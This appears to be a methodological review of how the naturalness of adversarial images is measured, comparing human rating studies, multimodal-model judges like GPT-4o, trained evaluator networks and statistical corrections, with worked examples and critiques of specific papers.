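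A seventh study, which used an attack designed to work on unfamiliar models, gave a similar result. Fifty new participants rated the 108 images that misled the classifier. The altered images averaged −0.518 and the real ones 0.487, a gap of about 1.0.

These results cover one setting of each attack against one classifier. The researchers deliberately chose a resistant classifier, which they suggest may have forced the attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary one would require. The images might look more natural if the attacks faced a less resistant classifier, or if they used a higher perceptual weight and succeeded less often.

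### How the fakes change the ratings of real images

The real photographs in all six studies came from the same collection of 2,966, yet their average rating depended on which attack appeared beside them. It was between 0.919 and 1.029 in four studies, but only 0.715 beside ACA and 0.587 beside AdvPP. The drop beside AdvPP is larger than chance differences between groups of 50 would usually produce.

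Fazlija and colleagues attribute the differences in real images' scores between studies to the difficulty of the task. NCF often covers a whole picture in garish colour, so participants soon learn what a fake looks like and can safely call everything else real. AdvPP leaves subtler traces, so participants also suspect ordinary blurred backgrounds. The time participants spent on each image supports this explanation. It was about 8.3 seconds in the AdvPP study and 8.4 in the ACA study, compared with 5.9 to 6.6 seconds in the other four. The seventh study also fits this explanation, since its altered images scored almost the same as AdvPP's and its real images scored even lower.

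An evaluator therefore can't reuse the score of real images from an earlier study. That score differed by 0.44 between NCF and AdvPP, more than twice the margin, although the photographs came from the same collection. Comparing only the scores of altered images can also be misleading. SemAdv's images scored slightly higher than ACA's (−1.063 against −1.155), but the gap between real and altered images was smaller for ACA because its participants also doubted the real photographs. Fazlija and colleagues judge the two attacks about equally successful at going unnoticed.

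A full study costs about £215 per attack, including payments to people who fail the screening, so the researchers tried GPT-4o as a cheaper first check.

### Smaller studies

Many evaluations use fewer people and simpler tests, and their results support narrower claims. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvWT, an attack that adds rust, dirt and peeling paint to pictures of traffic signs. In its evaluation, 32 people saw ten groups of images, each with a real sign and one altered sign from each of three attacks. They scored every image from 1 ("highly unrealistic") to 5 ("highly realistic") without knowing which was which. Real signs averaged 4.17, AdvWT 3.66, an attack with laser beams 2.17 and one with shadows 1.66.

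The researchers analysed the scores with a Friedman test, which ranks the four kinds of image for each participant and checks whether the rankings agree more than chance would allow. For N participants and k kinds of image, the statistic is

χ² = 12 / (Nk(k + 1)) · ΣRⱼ² − 3N(k + 1),

where Rⱼ is the sum of the ranks for one kind of image. With 32 participants and four kinds, it can range from 0 to 96. The result was 72.33, with a p-value around 10⁻¹⁵, so the four kinds certainly did not look equally realistic.

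That result can't show whether AdvWT passes for real. If all 32 people ranked the laser image third and the shadow image last, and split evenly over whether the real sign or AdvWT came first, AdvWT would be indistinguishable from real signs by rank, but the statistic would still be 86.4. If everyone instead ranked the real sign first and AdvWT second, it would be 96. Both values are highly significant because the laser and shadow images are enough to produce a large statistic.

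Irshad and colleagues say AdvWT's score closely matches that of real signs. The gap of 0.51 is much smaller than the gaps for the other two attacks, but they report no equivalence test, and a gap that size could not pass one with a margin below 0.51. The crude laser and shadow images may also have made AdvWT look better by contrast, much as NCF's garish colours made real photographs easier to accept. The study supports the claim that AdvWT looks more realistic than two rival attacks. Photographs of signs that had really rusted and peeled would be the best comparison for testing whether its damage looks genuine.

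*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design. It presents a way to alter personal photographs so that multimodal models can't work out where they were taken. Three experts scored the results on two five-point scales. They judged naturalness from the altered picture alone and similarity by comparing it with the original.

The researchers described every level in words. On the naturalness scale, a 5 means a viewer would not notice the alteration without close inspection or deliberate comparison. A 4 means only careful inspection reveals it, and a 3 means a viewer might reasonably suspect a modification. A 2 means the damage is plain, and a 1 means it is severe. On the similarity scale, a 5 means the two pictures are hard to tell apart without comparing pixels, and a 3 means the picture is a mildly modified version of the original.

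Such descriptions make an average easier to interpret. The method averaged above 4.85 on both scales. An average of 4.85 could mean that the experts gave 85% of the images a 5 and the rest a 4.

The naturalness scale describes how visible "the perturbation" is, so the experts know there is one. Their ratings therefore measure how well an informed viewer can see the alteration, rather than whether people would take the picture for an unmodified one. The scale's descriptions also focus on noise, rough edges and colour shifts, which are typical of pixel attacks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their diffusion method has trouble preserving small text, and a garbled shop sign doesn't fit any of the levels well.

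Three experts are also too few to represent viewers in general, however many pictures they score. The reported averages let readers compare the protection methods with one another, but they include no score for untouched photographs. Adding some to the set without telling the experts would have shown how close to 5 an ordinary picture scores.

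## Setting up a multimodal model or a trained network as the judge

Human ratings are slow, so many evaluators use software to score the images. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, timed three ways of rating 175 test images for an attack that moves and rotates the objects in a picture. People took about 43 minutes, GPT-4o took four minutes, and a small network trained on earlier scores took five seconds. But an automatic score depends on the question, the examples and the version of the judge, so an evaluator has to settle these before scoring any images and then keep them fixed.

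### Writing the prompt

The judge gets one image when rating naturalness and a pair when rating similarity. Scoring each pair in both orders guards against a preference for whichever image comes first. Each image or pair should go into a fresh conversation. People in the SCOOTER studies gave the same real photographs lower scores when subtle fakes appeared beside them, and earlier images in a conversation may shift the judge's standard in the same way.

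The question put to the judge needs as much care as the choice of images. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o score their relit photographs on a four-point scale with three fields: visual naturalness, physical consistency and adversarial likelihood. The same image can do well on one field and badly on another. A relit street may look pleasant although its shadows point the wrong way, and a badly compressed photograph may look unnatural although nobody has attacked it. Adversarial likelihood also seems to be scored in the opposite direction from the other two, since an image that looks more like an attack should get a lower naturalness score. Liu and colleagues report one average per attack, but they don't explain in their description of the metric how the three fields contribute to it.

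Ruan and colleagues scored visual realism and physical plausibility separately, each from 0 to 4. Realism covers blur, odd colours and traces of an image generator. Plausibility covers whether objects have support and whether the light and shadows make sense. Two older attacks both scored 2.0 for realism, but their plausibility scores were 2.1 and 1.0. A single naturalness score would not have shown that the difference was in plausibility.

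The prompt's wording can also bias the judge. Ruan and colleagues' prompt describes the pictures as "images generated by a model", and its only worked example is a blurry picture with a floating object, which gets a 1 and a 2. Both details push GPT-4o toward finding faults. Two of the three published sample assessments mention floating objects as a flaw. They may be correct, since the attack does move objects, but the same prompt could also lead GPT-4o to find faults in an ordinary photograph. A more neutral prompt would leave out where the pictures came from and include an example that deserves a high score.

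The prompt should define every level of the scale in words, and the write-up should state where the scale starts, because "four-point scale" could describe a scale from 0 to 4 or from 1 to 4. A score of 2.11 is 53% of the way up the first scale but only 37% of the way up the second.

For the judge to reason before scoring, the prompt has to ask for the reasoning first. These models write their answers in order, so an explanation that comes after the score cannot affect it. Ruan and colleagues ask the judge to assess realism, then plausibility, and then give both scores in a fixed format so that a program can extract them.

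A judge may give the same image different scores on different runs. Suppose scores vary between images with a standard deviation of s, and repeated scores of one image vary with a standard deviation of r. If the judge scores n images m times each, the standard error of the average is

√[(s² + r²/m) / n].

With s at 0.8, r at 0.5 and 300 images, the standard error is 0.054 after one run and 0.049 after three. Scoring 900 different images once takes the same number of judgments as the three runs and lowers the standard error to 0.031. Adding images is therefore better than repeating runs when only the average matters. Repeats help more when individual scores matter, such as when they will be used to train a network, but they don't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

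A name such as GPT-4o covers several dated releases, which may score the same images differently. The evaluator should record the exact release, the sampling settings and the full prompt.

### Reading a score against unaltered images

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to score infrared images on a five-point scale. Their attack is a cold patch, worn under a person's outer garment, that makes infrared image-and-text models misread the scene. They gave GPT-5 the same criteria, wording and output format for clean and attacked images, so that any change in score would come from the patch, not the prompt.

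The clean images averaged only 3.26 out of 5, perhaps because infrared pictures lack the colour and fine texture of ordinary photographs. Images with the new patch averaged between 2.25 and 2.37, depending on the victim model. A patched score of 2.33 was a loss of 0.93 from the clean images, but the damage might look much worse without the clean average for comparison.

Hu, Dong and colleagues call the score a "perceptual sanity check" and warn that it does not show the patch to be invisible in infrared. They leave human validation and tests of the judge's sensitivity to its set-up for future work. Their results support this limited use. Against one victim model, the new patch succeeded on 94% of images, compared with 23% for the best of three older attacks. The new patch scored 2.33 for naturalness, and the older ones scored 2.08 to 2.21. A small change in the prompt might reverse differences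 of that size, but the scores are some evidence that the new patch didn't gain its success by looking far worse.

The scores of unaltered images differ widely between protocols:

| Images | Judge | Scale | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relit photographs (ITA) | GPT-4o | Four-point | 3.65 | 2.11 to 2.17 |
| Infrared images with a patch | GPT-5 | Five-point | 3.26 | 2.25 to 2.37 |
| Vehicles in a simulator (UYE) | GPT-4o | 0 to 10 | 5.23 | 5.86 |

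Clean photographs score 3.65 out of 4 on ITA's naturalness scale, so an attack that scores 2.11 has lowered the score by 1.54 points, not 1.89. Scoring clean images also helps to separate an attack's effect on naturalness from its success in fooling the classifier. The Natural Light Attack, an older method that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, lowered one classifier's accuracy by only 3 points but reduced the naturalness score by 1.33.

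Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o a photograph of a plainly painted bus as an example of a 10, yet the unpainted vehicle in their simulator averaged only 5.23. The most likely reason is that the example was a photograph and the vehicle was computer graphics, so GPT-4o's scores may reflect the rendering as well as the paint. Examples from the same simulator would probably have set the scale better. The UYE camouflage scored 5.86 out of 10, which sounds mediocre but was excellent on this scale because it was higher than the bare vehicle's score.

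### Testing a prompt against people

Xie and colleagues built their prompt from two parts and tested what each contributed. In the first part, they ask GPT-4o to locate the object and describe it before scoring its pattern. In the second, they give it two example images with scores, the bus with a 10 and a car in a colourful test pattern with a 0.

The researchers rendered vehicles with seven camouflage patterns, using 100 randomly chosen settings, and 20 volunteers rated how natural the images looked. GPT-4o scored the same images with a plain prompt, with each of the two parts alone, and with both together. They ran each version three times and averaged the scores.

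| Pattern | People | Plain prompt | Steps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background match | 6.35 | 6.50 | 6.22 | 6.29 | 6.76 |
| LAP | 5.38 | 7.34 | 5.39 | 7.24 | 6.08 |
| NAP | 5.37 | 6.39 | 5.23 | 6.09 | 5.31 |
| TPA | 4.42 | 6.75 | 6.09 | 6.63 | 5.92 |
| FCA | 3.13 | 5.10 | 3.51 | 4.69 | 4.59 |
| TCEGA | 2.26 | 6.82 | 4.34 | 6.04 | 4.50 |
| CAMOU | 1.65 | 4.68 | 4.93 | 4.19 | 3.59 |
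| Correlation with people | | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

The rise from 0.60 to 0.93 looks decisive, but each correlation rests on only seven pairs of averages. The hundreds of images behind them make each average steadier without adding more patterns to compare. An approximate confidence interval for a correlation r comes from converting it to

z = ½ · ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), or 0.5 for seven patterns. For the plain prompt, z is 0.70, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.28 to 1.68. Converted back, that is a correlation between −0.27 and 0.93. For the combined prompt, the interval is 0.61 to 0.99. The plain prompt might therefore be useless or very good, while the combined one is probably at least fair.

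Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real improvement, because all the prompts were tested on the same seven patterns. A standard test that accounts for this gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference between the plain and combined prompts, though this figure is rough because there are so few patterns.

Much of the difference comes from one pattern, TCEGA. People rated it 2.26, while GPT-4o rated it 6.82 with the plain prompt and 4.50 with the combined prompt. Without TCEGA, the correlations would be 0.85 and 0.94. Xie and colleagues also chose the best of four prompts using the same data on which they reported its correlation, which tends to make the reported correlation too high. Testing the chosen prompt on a new set of patterns would give a fairer estimate.

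A high correlation also says nothing about whether the two sets of scores use the scale in the same way. People's averages ran from 1.65 to 6.35, a range of 4.70 points, while GPT-4o's ran from 3.59 to 6.76 with the combined prompt, a range of 3.16. The best-fitting straight line is

GPT-4o's score = 2.89 + 0.58 × people's score.

GPT-4o would give about 4.1 to a pattern that people rate at 2, and about 6.4 to one that they rate at 6. A one-point improvement in people's ratings therefore raises GPT-4o's score by little more than half a point, and GPT-4o rates the ugliest patterns much too high. With any fixed pass mark, the choice of judge can change whether a pattern passes. If a study required a score of 5, TPA would pass with GPT-4o (5.92) and fail with people (4.42).

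Xie and colleagues conclude that combining the steps and examples in one prompt gave smaller discrepancies in both ranking and score, but the steps alone gave slightly closer scores. The average gap between GPT-4o's scores and people's was 1.10 points with the steps alone, 1.19 with both, 1.82 with the examples alone and 2.15 with the plain prompt. The combined prompt gave the best ranking, with only NAP and TPA swapped. Asking for a description first seems to have helped most to stop GPT-4o from overrating patterns. The examples mainly improved the order, most visibly by moving CAMOU to last place.

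An evaluator who needs scores on the human scale could fit a line like the one above, check it on patterns left out of the fit, and then use it to convert later results. Agreement on pattern averages doesn't show that the judge can score a single image correctly. Showing that requires a separate test.

### Networks that learn from scores

A trained evaluator, such as the one in UYE's objective, always gives the same image the same score, but a multimodal judge may not. The evaluator can be trained on scores from people, a multimodal judge or both.

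Li and colleagues trained theirs on people. Their network, Dual Prior Alignment (DPA), learns from the ratings and gaze recordings in their PAN dataset. It scores an image in three steps:

1. A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, turns the image into a list of features, f.
2. The network compares f with five learned lists of features, one for each rating from 1 to 5. It converts the similarities into a probability for each rating.
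3. It multiplies each rating by its probability and adds up the results to get the predicted average score.

Li and colleagues call the five learned lists prototypes. They introduced them after participants described having vague criteria for each rating and choosing the one that fitted best. If z_k is the prototype for rating k, the probability of that rating is

p_k = exp(cos(f, z_k)) / Σ_j exp(cos(f, z_j)),

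where cos is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1.

Training minimises a sum of three terms:

(predicted average − human average)² + 8 · KL(p‖r) + 3 · ‖A − S‖².

The first term penalizes errors in the predicted average rating. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities p are from the actual shares r of people who chose each rating. It distinguishes an image that everyone rates 3 from one that half the people rate 1 and the other half rate 5, although both average 3. The third term compares A, a map of the image regions that most affect the prediction, with S, a map of where people looked. Li and colleagues added it because other networks could predict scores from irrelevant background details.

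The two extra terms raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.69, for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same images, to 0.75. The gaze term had a larger effect on what the network relied on. The similarity between the network's attention map and human gaze was 0.21 for the ordinary network and 0.72 for DPA.

Anyone who rebuilds DPA from the printed formulas will run into two problems. First, KL(p‖r) is infinite whenever nobody chose one of the five ratings, so the program has to add a small constant to r. This must be common with only 10 to 15 ratings per image. Second, the cosines are too small to give confident predictions. Even a perfect match with one prototype and a complete mismatch with the other four gives a probability of only 65%, so the predicted average always falls between about 1.9 and 4.1. The network can still rank images well, but an evaluator who wants to use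 its scores directly should check whether the code scales up the cosines before converting them to probabilities.

Xie and colleagues' evaluator, the ResNet-101 trained on GPT-4o's scores, is simpler and uses no human ratings. Training it to minimise the average squared error tends to narrow the range of its scores. If it can't distinguish two images that GPT-4o scored 3 and 7, its best prediction for both is 5. Its scores will therefore usually vary less than GPT-4o's, which already vary less than people's. The main paper doesn't report how well the network predicts GPT-4o's scores on images outside its training data.

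Ruan and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a network on scores from GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 100,000 images with randomly moved and rotated objects, and people checked the scores and corrected some of them. The network uses DINOv2 features and has separate outputs for realism and plausibility, each a level from 0 to 4. Its 75% accuracy on test images measures how well it reproduces scores that came mostly from GPT-4o, not how well it predicts people's judgments.

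Human ratings are the better training data if the evaluator can afford them, because a network trained on a multimodal judge's scores also learns that judge's biases. If the evaluator can only afford a multimodal judge, having people correct a sample of its scores at least reveals its worst biases before the network learns them.

### Why scores don't transfer between papers

Naturalness scores are comparable only within the same run, even when they come from one paper. In Xie and colleagues' prompt test, the aligned GPT-4o gave TPA 5.92 and CAMOU 3.59. In their main comparison, the same model gave TPA 4.59 and CAMOU 4.23, which shrank the gap from 2.33 points to 0.36. Human scores also changed, with LAP's falling from 5.38 to 3.65. The two comparisons may have used different views of the vehicles, which can change naturalness a great deal.

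Copying a judge's scores from one paper into another is riskier still, and this has probably happened with the wrinkle attack. Hu and colleagues compare their wrinkled images with clean photographs and three other attacks: the Natural Light Attack, a shadow attack and ITA. The GPT-4o scores and accuracies for the clean photographs and those three attacks, on four victim models, match Liu and colleagues' table to two decimal places.

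A new run would almost certainly have given different numbers. ITA chooses its lamps by random search, so a repeat produces different images, and GPT-4o's scoring also varies. Even if each new average had a one in five chance of matching to the second decimal place, all 12 scores for the attacks would match only about once in 240 million attempts.

An arithmetic error supports the same conclusion. In Liu and colleagues' image-captioning results, scored by GPT-4, ITA lowers one model's score from 74.96 to 62.01. That is a drop of 12.95, but their table gives 11.88. Hu and colleagues' table has the same two scores and the same incorrect drop.

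Hu and colleagues write that all methods had the same scoring prompt and protocol. Even if they reused Liu and colleagues' prompt word for word, the old and new scores could come from different releases of GPT-4o or different settings. Comparing the scores for the clean photographs would normally reveal such a shift, but the reported score of 3.65 also matches the earlier table and so probably comes from the earlier run.

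On the four victim models, the optimised wrinkles scored between 0.18 and 0.55 higher than ITA. If GPT-4o's scores for the same images had risen by 0.2 points between the two runs, the smallest of these advantages would disappear. The comparison between random and optimised wrinkles is more reliable, because Hu and colleagues had to score both themselves.

The prompt may also have favoured the wrinkles. Liu and colleagues describe it in their supplement as a test of "illumination naturalness". Wrinkles mainly bend shapes and change the brightness only mildly, so a picture with badly distorted objects could still do well. A fair comparison would need a prompt that covers both distorted shapes and unnatural lighting.

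Reusing accuracies is less of a problem. A fixed classifier gives the same labels to the same images, so its accuracy on them doesn't depend on who runs it. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) uses the same 300 photographs as ITA, and its accuracies for the three earlier attacks match Liu and colleagues' figures exactly. Regenerating the attacked images might change them, but the published accuracies remain valid for the original ones.

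To compare naturalness with older attacks, the evaluator should obtain or regenerate those attacks' images and score them together with the new images and the clean photographs, in random order and with the same version of the judge. If that is impossible, the evaluator should report the published scores in a separate column, with their source, and should not use small differences between the published and new scores to decide which attack looks better.

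## Checking automatic scores against human ratings

An automatic judge can replace human raters only if its scores match theirs. They can match in three ways:

1. Ranking attacks: the judge's average scores put the attacks in the same order as people's averages do.
2. Ranking single images: among images from one attack, the judge gives higher scores to those that people find more natural.
3. Getting the level right: a given score from the judge means the same as that score from people.

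Suppose people score two images from attack A at 1 and 3 and two from attack B at 3 and 5, and an automatic judge gives the same four images 3, 1, 5 and 3. Both sets of scores average 2 for A and 4 for B, so the judge ranks the attacks correctly and gives each the right average score. But it reverses the order of the images within each attack, and its correlation with people over the four images is zero. If the judge added 2 to every score, its rankings of the attacks and the images would stay the same, but its average scores would be 2 points too high.

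A judge used only to find the most natural-looking attack must rank attacks correctly. If it is used to pick out the worst images or to train a smaller network on its scores, it must rank individual images correctly. When a score has to reach a fixed threshold, its absolute value must be accurate. An equivalence test such as SCOOTER's depends on the gap between the scores of altered and real images, so a constant error cancels out, but a stretched scale makes the gap too large. *BenGER* (2026), a study of automatic grading in German law, reports several statistics for similar reasons.

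Ranking attacks is usually the easiest task for an automatic score, because random errors on single images mostly cancel out in an average. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five language models with human votes on 4,000 contests between nine AI systems. On single contests, the median Cohen's kappa was only 0.22 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the models still put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as people did, but another model got 15 pairs wrong.

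Errors that favour one kind of attack don't cancel out. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) describes an extreme case from web search, in which a word-matching rule decided which passages were relevant. The rule gave its highest grades to the passages retrieved by systems that work like it, so the resulting ranking of search systems correlated negatively with the ranking from official labels. A naturalness judge that misses deformed backgrounds would likewise favour attacks that deform them.

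*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* compared nine systems, which were too few to determine from the rankings alone whether a judge's errors were random or systematic. Tests on adversarial images often compare fewer items, such as the seven vehicle patterns in Xie and colleagues' prompt test.

### GPT-4o on the SCOOTER images

In 2025, Fazlija and colleagues had GPT-4o score all 2,966 real photographs from their studies and the 6,924 altered images that had misled the classifier. GPT-4o rated each image separately on the human participants' scale, from −2 (modified) to +2 (real). The researchers adapted the prompt from the participants' instructions, including the warning that real photographs might be unclear or have odd indoor colours. They asked for only the number, so GPT-4o didn't write out any reasoning first.

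Scoring 2,966 images this way cost about $4.90 at June 2025 prices, compared with about £215 ($293) for a human study of one attack.

| Images | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o minus people | Share GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | −1.063 | −0.905 | +0.16 | 89% |
| cAdv | −1.674 | −1.409 | +0.27 | 90% |
| NCF | −1.687 | −1.502 | +0.19 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | −1.386 | −1.510 | −0.12 | 89% |
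| AdvPP | −0.519 | 0.498 | +1.02 | 29% |
| ACA | −1.155 | −0.628 | +0.53 | 61% |
| Real photographs | 0.873 | 1.807 | +0.93 | 4% at most |

The two rankings of the six attacks have a correlation of 0.77, which is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random order would do at least as well about one time in 20. GPT-4o put DiffAttack last, less than 0.01 below NCF, and swapping those two would have raised the correlation to 0.89.

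GPT-4o made its largest error on AdvPP, the attack that people found most convincing and for which the judge therefore mattered most. People scored AdvPP's images at −0.52, on the modified side of the scale. GPT-4o scored them at +0.50, on the real side, and rated only 29% of them as modified. An evaluator who accepted every attack with a positive GPT-4o score as natural would have accepted AdvPP.

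But GPT-4o also overrated the real photographs, by 0.93, so much of its error on AdvPP cancels out when the evaluator subtracts AdvPP's rating from theirs. The gap between real photographs and AdvPP's images was 1.11 for people and 1.31 for GPT-4o, both far above SCOOTER's tolerance of 0.2. GPT-4o exaggerated the gap for the other five attacks too, by up to 0.93 for DiffAttack. It used more of the scale than people did, so its gaps can't replace theirs in an equivalence test.

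Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only as a rough first check, and the results support that use if the check relies on the gap. A wide gap is a good reason to improve an attack before paying for a human study. A narrow gap would prove little, because people easily detected all six attacks, so the test can't show how GPT-4o would score an attack that people accept as real.

Because GPT-4o scores one image at a time, its score for the real photographs is the same whichever attack is being tested, so the evaluator needs to have them scored only once. But that score can't reflect the doubt people felt about real photographs when the fakes beside them were subtle.

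The study doesn't report how well GPT-4o ranks individual images, but the researchers have published both sets of ratings, so anyone can calculate it. GPT-4o's scores for AdvPP had a standard deviation of 1.52 (the maximum possible on this scale is 2). The average of +0.50 therefore mixes many confident verdicts of "real" with many confident verdicts of "modified". Anyone selecting only the most natural images would need to know whether people divide the images the same way.

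### Standard metrics on the same images

Fazlija and colleagues tested how well 15 metrics that compare an altered image with its original, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, rank images. For each attack, they correlated the metric's scores with the average human rating of each image. TOPIQ, a network trained to predict image quality, did best on four of the six attacks.

| Attack | Human ratings per image | Rank correlation of TOPIQ with people | Best of the 15 metrics |
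|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 8.8 | 0.459 | TOPIQ |
| cAdv | 3.4 | −0.057 | PieAPP, 0.169 |
| NCF | 1.7 | 0.127 | PSNR, 0.149 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | 0.267 | TOPIQ |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | 0.097 | TOPIQ |
| ACA | 2.3 | 0.135 | TOPIQ |

TOPIQ exceeded 0.3 only on SemAdv. SSIM had the lowest correlation there, at 0.071, perhaps because SemAdv changes hue, which SSIM often ignores.

Noise in the human ratings accounts for some of these low figures. If an image has only one or two ratings, even a perfect metric can't predict them well. Its highest possible correlation with the human averages is roughly the square root of their reliability. Single ratings from the screened raters of Li and colleagues' vehicle images had a correlation of 0.34 with one another. If SCOOTER's raters agreed equally well, the highest possible correlation would be about 0.68 for NCF and 0.92 for AdvPP. TOPIQ's 0.097 on AdvPP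 is so far below 0.92 that noise is an unlikely explanation, unless AdvPP's images all look about equally natural.

Another likely reason for the low figures is that the metrics measure similarity to an original that the participants never saw.

Fazlija and colleagues also computed the Fréchet distance, the distribution distance used in FID, with DINOv2 features. Lower values should mean more realistic images. NCF, which people found the most obvious attack, had the lowest value (147), and AdvPP had the highest (1,865). The ranking of all six attacks by this distance was the exact reverse of the human ranking.

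Something other than poor features probably caused such a complete reversal. The researchers compared all the real photographs with only the successful images from each attack, about 2,735 for NCF and 241 for AdvPP. The Fréchet distance tends to be larger for small sets, and 241 images cover only part of the subject matter in the full collection. An attack could therefore lower its distance just by succeeding more often. Measuring the distance between the unaltered originals of those 241 images and the full collection would show how much of the 1,865 is unrelated to the attack.

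The kernel distance gave a more sensible result, and its usual estimate doesn't have this small-sample bias. It ranked SemAdv and AdvPP in the top two, as people did, but in the opposite order. However, it put NCF third.

The researchers also combined eight measures by giving each attack points for its rank on each measure. NCF came first with 31 of a possible 40 points, and AdvPP came fifth with 17. Two of the measures, recall and coverage, are higher when the altered images cover more of the real collection, which again favours an attack with many successes. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that evaluators can't rely on these metrics alone. An evaluator who uses a distribution distance should at least compare the same photographs, in equal numbers, for every attack.

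### Newer judges

GPT-4o's 2025 results may not apply to current models. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), four judges chose between human-written and model-written critiques of images. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 agreed on 85.8% of pairs, but GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5 agreed on only 52.4%. Rerunning the SCOOTER test with a current model would take little work because the images and human ratings are already public.

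Tests of newer judges on other kinds of images give very different results:

- *ImagenWorld* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.70 between a multimodal judge and people who rated generated images. These were close to the correlations between one person and another. It still advises using people to assess visual defects.
- In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), three judges scored how similar two images were, and their scores correlated with people's at 0.41 to 0.56. When GPT and people chose between images in sets of three, they agreed 61% of the time, with a kappa of 0.22.
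- *GUI-GenBench* (2026) had judges and four experts score generated software screens by the same criteria. The correlations were between 0.958 and 0.993 for five image generators.

Agreement may be highest on software screens because a screen either contains the right buttons and text or it doesn't. Naturalness is less clear-cut, and the flaws in adversarial images resemble the visual defects for which *ImagenWorld* still recommends human raters. None of these three studies tested adversarial images, so they give only a rough idea of what to expect.

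A more capable judge also may not be a better stand-in for people. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 84.4% of yes-or-no questions about AI-generated images and Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 81.3%, while the best human result was 72.9%. Such a judge might detect flaws that most people miss. That would help an evaluator detect altered images, but the judge would rate an attack as less natural than people would.

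Two 2026 studies compared newer automatic judges with human raters on adversarial images. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents LoSA, an attack that recolours the inside of a familiar logo and adds it to visible and infrared pictures. Both people and GPT-6.1 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, gave LoSA higher average naturalness scores than the rival patches in both kinds of picture.

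This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only which method came first. With at most five methods compared, two judges choosing at random would agree on the winner at least one time in five. The winner was probably also easy to pick, since LoSA keeps the outline of a real logo. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many people took part or how closely the two sets of scores correlate, so we can't tell from this result whether GPT-6.1 Sol ranks individual images well or whether its scores are too high or too low overall.

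The other study, *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives the opposite impression. Its attack adds clouds and haze to aerial and satellite pictures so that a search system retrieves text about the weather. The researchers showed one altered picture to 37 multimodal models and 30 people and asked whether the clouds looked artificial. Nineteen models (51%) and 21 people (70%) said yes. The researchers suggest that people are more likely than the models to see the clouds as artificial.

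A difference of 19 percentage points could easily be chance. Across both groups, 40 of 67 answers were yes, a share p of 0.597. If the groups really had the same tendency to say yes, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√[p(1 − p)(1/37 + 1/30)] = 0.12.

The difference of 0.19 is about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 points in the models' direction to 42 in people's. 21 out of 30 differs significantly from an even split and 19 out of 37 doesn't, but that doesn't show that the groups differ from each other.

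The models' votes are also less independent than this calculation assumes, because many of the models are closely related, though related models often disagreed. The standard version of Qwen3-VL-235B labeled the clouds artificial and the "thinking" version labeled them natural. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the labels were reversed.

More votes on the same picture wouldn't show whether the result holds for other pictures. The study also included no picture with real clouds. Asking whether clouds are artificial may make people suspicious of any cloud, so about 70% might have called real clouds artificial too.

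Some evaluators compare several automatic judges with one another instead of with people. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as a jury, with kappas between 0.37 and 0.69, and recommends treating the scores as relative rankings. A jury doesn't replace a human check, because judges can agree when they all miss the same flaws.

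Two models from the same company may also use a scale differently when they serve as judges. *XSPA* (2026), which presents an attack that alters pixels along an X shape, used GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini to score image captions from 0 to 30. Their rankings correlated at 0.58, but GPT-4's scores were 3.3 points higher on average.

### Correcting a judge with a human-rated subset

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between a cheap judge and an expensive human study. People can rate a sample of the images, and the evaluator can use their ratings to correct the judge's average:

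1. For each attack, draw a random sample of the altered images, and draw another sample from the real photographs. Don't choose images by their scores from the judge.
2. Have people rate the two samples together, since the altered images affect how people see the real ones.
3. Run the judge on every image, including the samples.
4. Within each sample, measure how the judge's scores relate to people's, and use that relation to correct the judge's average over all the images.

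For step 4, write H for the average human score in the sample, J for the judge's average in the sample and J_all for its average over all the images. The corrected average is

H + b · (J_all − J).

Here b is the slope of the line that best predicts people's scores from the judge's. It equals ρ · σ_H / σ_J, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores across individual images, and σ_H and σ_J are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores.

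Suppose an attack produces 1,000 successful images and people rate 200 of them. On those 200, the human ratings average −0.50 and the judge's scores average 0.45. Over all 1,000, the judge's scores average 0.50. If σ_H is 0.8, σ_J is 1.2 and ρ is 0.6, then b is 0.4, and the corrected average is −0.50 + 0.4 × 0.05 = −0.48. This estimate starts from the human average and uses the judge's scores only to adjust for the rated images being slightly less natural than the rest.

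With n images in the sample and N in total, the standard error of the corrected average is about

σ_H · √[(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N].

In the example, this is 0.048, compared with 0.057 for the 200 human scores alone. The improvement depends on ρ, so how well the judge ranks images matters even if the evaluator only wants averages. If N is very large and ρ is 0.3, 100 human-rated images give about as much precision as 110 would without the judge. The equivalent number is about 196 for a ρ of 0.7 and 526 for a ρ of 0.9. If the judge's scores are too high or too low on average, the correction removes that error.

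This formula covers only the uncertainty from the choice of images. Different people would also have given different ratings, so the evaluator should calculate the final interval by repeatedly resampling both people and images.

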